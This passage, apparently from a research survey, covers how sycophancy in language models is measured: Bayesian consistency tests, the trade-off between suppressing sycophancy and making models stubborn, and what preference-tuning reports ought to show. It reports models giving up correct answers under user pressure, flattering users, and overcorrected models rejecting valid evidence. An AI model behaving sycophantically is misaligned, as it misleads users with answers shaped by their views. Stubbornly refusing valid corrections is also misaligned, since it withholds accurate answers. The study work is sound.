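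Some replies don't fit either category. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false claims in five languages and found that models often surround a correction with affirming phrases. A study with 300 crowdworkers found that a correction's phrasing was related to how well it changed people's beliefs. Lee saw a similar mismatch in OLMo 2 7B, which opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but kept most of its correct answers. A judge that reads only the first sentence would call these replies sycophantic, even when they would be marked correct against an answer key.

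### Bayesian tests

Evaluators can also do without an answer key by testing whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing the evidence:

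$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1 - P(X))}$$

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of success. It also thinks that a friendly opening is 60% likely in negotiations that succeed and 30% likely in those that fail. After a friendly opening, it should put the chance of success at 57%. When asked, it says 60% if nobody offers an opinion, 65% if a stranger predicts success and 80% if the user does.

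Atwell and colleagues measure sycophancy in two ways. The first is how much further the model's estimate moves when the opinion comes from the user instead of the stranger. Here the estimate is 65% with the stranger's opinion and 80% with the user's, a difference of 0.77 in log-odds. This comparison allows for the possibility that anyone's opinion contains some information. The second is the change in the model's distance from the Bayesian answer, which grows from 3 points without an opinion to 23 points with the user's.

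In all six models tested, the user's opinion had a larger effect than a stranger's. The difference ranged from 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 52%, to 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B, enough to raise it to 76%. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 in response to the user's opinion, but it also moved by 0.32 in response to a stranger's.

This method can handle moral and cultural questions, but it depends on probabilities that models are bad at stating. Even when the prompt contained no opinion, the models' answers were typically about 30 percentage points away from the Bayesian ones. Averaging five answers instead of taking one reduced Llama 3.2 1B's extra movement from 1.16 to 0.35. A model that starts from a bad estimate can also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

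Sycophancy can even improve a model's score on the distance measure. If a model reacts too little to evidence, a user's opinion may push it closer to the Bayesian answer by accident. Atwell and colleagues found such improvements in most models, so they report underreaction and overreaction separately.

### Whether reducing sycophancy makes models stubborn

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used DPO to teach four open models to keep correct answers under pressure. They then measured how often the models accepted valid evidence that an answer was wrong. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers 33 points less often after training, but it also accepted valid evidence about 50 points less often.

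For three of the models, the training reduced yielding on all four datasets. In nine of these twelve cases, the model also became less willing to accept evidence in at least one of two wordings, though some of these losses were trivial, including one of 1.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B was an encouraging exception on questions about obscure people and things, where its yielding rate fell by 42 points and its rate of accepting evidence rose by about 10. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, seldom yielded before training and yielded more often after it. Training for firmness and openness together helped, but Ma and colleagues still found trade-offs in all four models.

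*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained to imitate non-sycophantic answers accepted only 27–47% of correct answers from a hesitant user. Models trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method accepted 65–80%. So whether training against sycophancy causes overcorrection depends on the method.

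Newer models show a similar pattern without any special training. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rate was only 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. The suggestion was right in half of the questions, so Opus 5 also rejected many good corrections. Prompts that warned models about deferring to users also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

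Hussain and Nielbo tested six ways of making models resist wrong answers from other models. The strongest published method helped models keep 7.9 points more of their correct MMLU answers, but they accepted 15.3 points fewer valid corrections. All five methods that demanded an immediate answer improved one of these measures and worsened the other. Asking the model to reason before answering was the only method that improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, and it did so only on MMLU subjects where the model could usually work out the answer.

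In signal detection terms, an instruction to hold firm can raise the model's threshold for giving way, but it adds no information that would help the model tell valid challenges from invalid ones. Working through the problem can help with that. Huang and Zhang saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often redid its arithmetic when challenged and usually ended up with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work. Lee could stop Qwen3-4B from abandoning correct answers by altering its internal activations, but the model then corrected only 1.5% of its wrong answers, down from 13.8%.

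Tests for stubbornness also have weaknesses. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) singles out GPT-5 with minimal reasoning as both often wrong and resistant to correction, but the study uses only two physics problems. COPE-Bench, introduced in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026), scores both sycophancy and stubbornness. Its stubbornness test supplies a passage that deliberately contradicts the facts and counts a model as stubborn if it gives the true answer instead of following the passage. That scoring may be right for document summarization, but it is a poor guide to how a model should respond to misinformation.

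### What to report

A report on preference tuning should give results for each training stage, using the same questions, settings and reply limits. It should keep tests with an answer key apart from scores based on people's or models' preferences, even if the preference scores include style control. And it should show how often the model gives way both when the user is right and when the user is wrong. For Olmo 3 7B, the existing results would look like this:

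| Type of result | Measure | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, answer key | MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 |
| | MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Preference, model judge | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 |
| Gives way, user wrong | Vague objection | 12.5% | 31.6% |
| | User names a wrong answer | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Gives way, user right | Vague objection | – | – |
| | User names the right answer | 76.4% | 71.2% |
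| Discrimination (d′) | User names an answer | 0.45 | 0.21 |

One row is empty because Blank and colleagues challenged only correct answers. Challenging incorrect answers too would show whether DPO made the model more likely to change its answers in general or worse at recognizing when it should.

The report should also give the number of answers challenged, the exact wording of the objections, and how often the model changes its answer when nobody objects. If a model does the grading, the report should include how well its grades match human grades. Flattery should have a separate row because, in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a chatbot persona's tendency to change factual answers under pressure did not reliably predict how generously it praised users' work.

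Test suites should never average deference with capability. Olmo 3's average on the eight tests its developers reported rose from 42.9 after SFT to 52.9 after DPO. Suppose the developers had added a ninth score for firmness, equal to 100 minus the rate at which the model gives way to vague, mistaken objections. That score would have fallen from 87.5 to 68.4, but the overall average would still have risen from 47.9 to 54.7.
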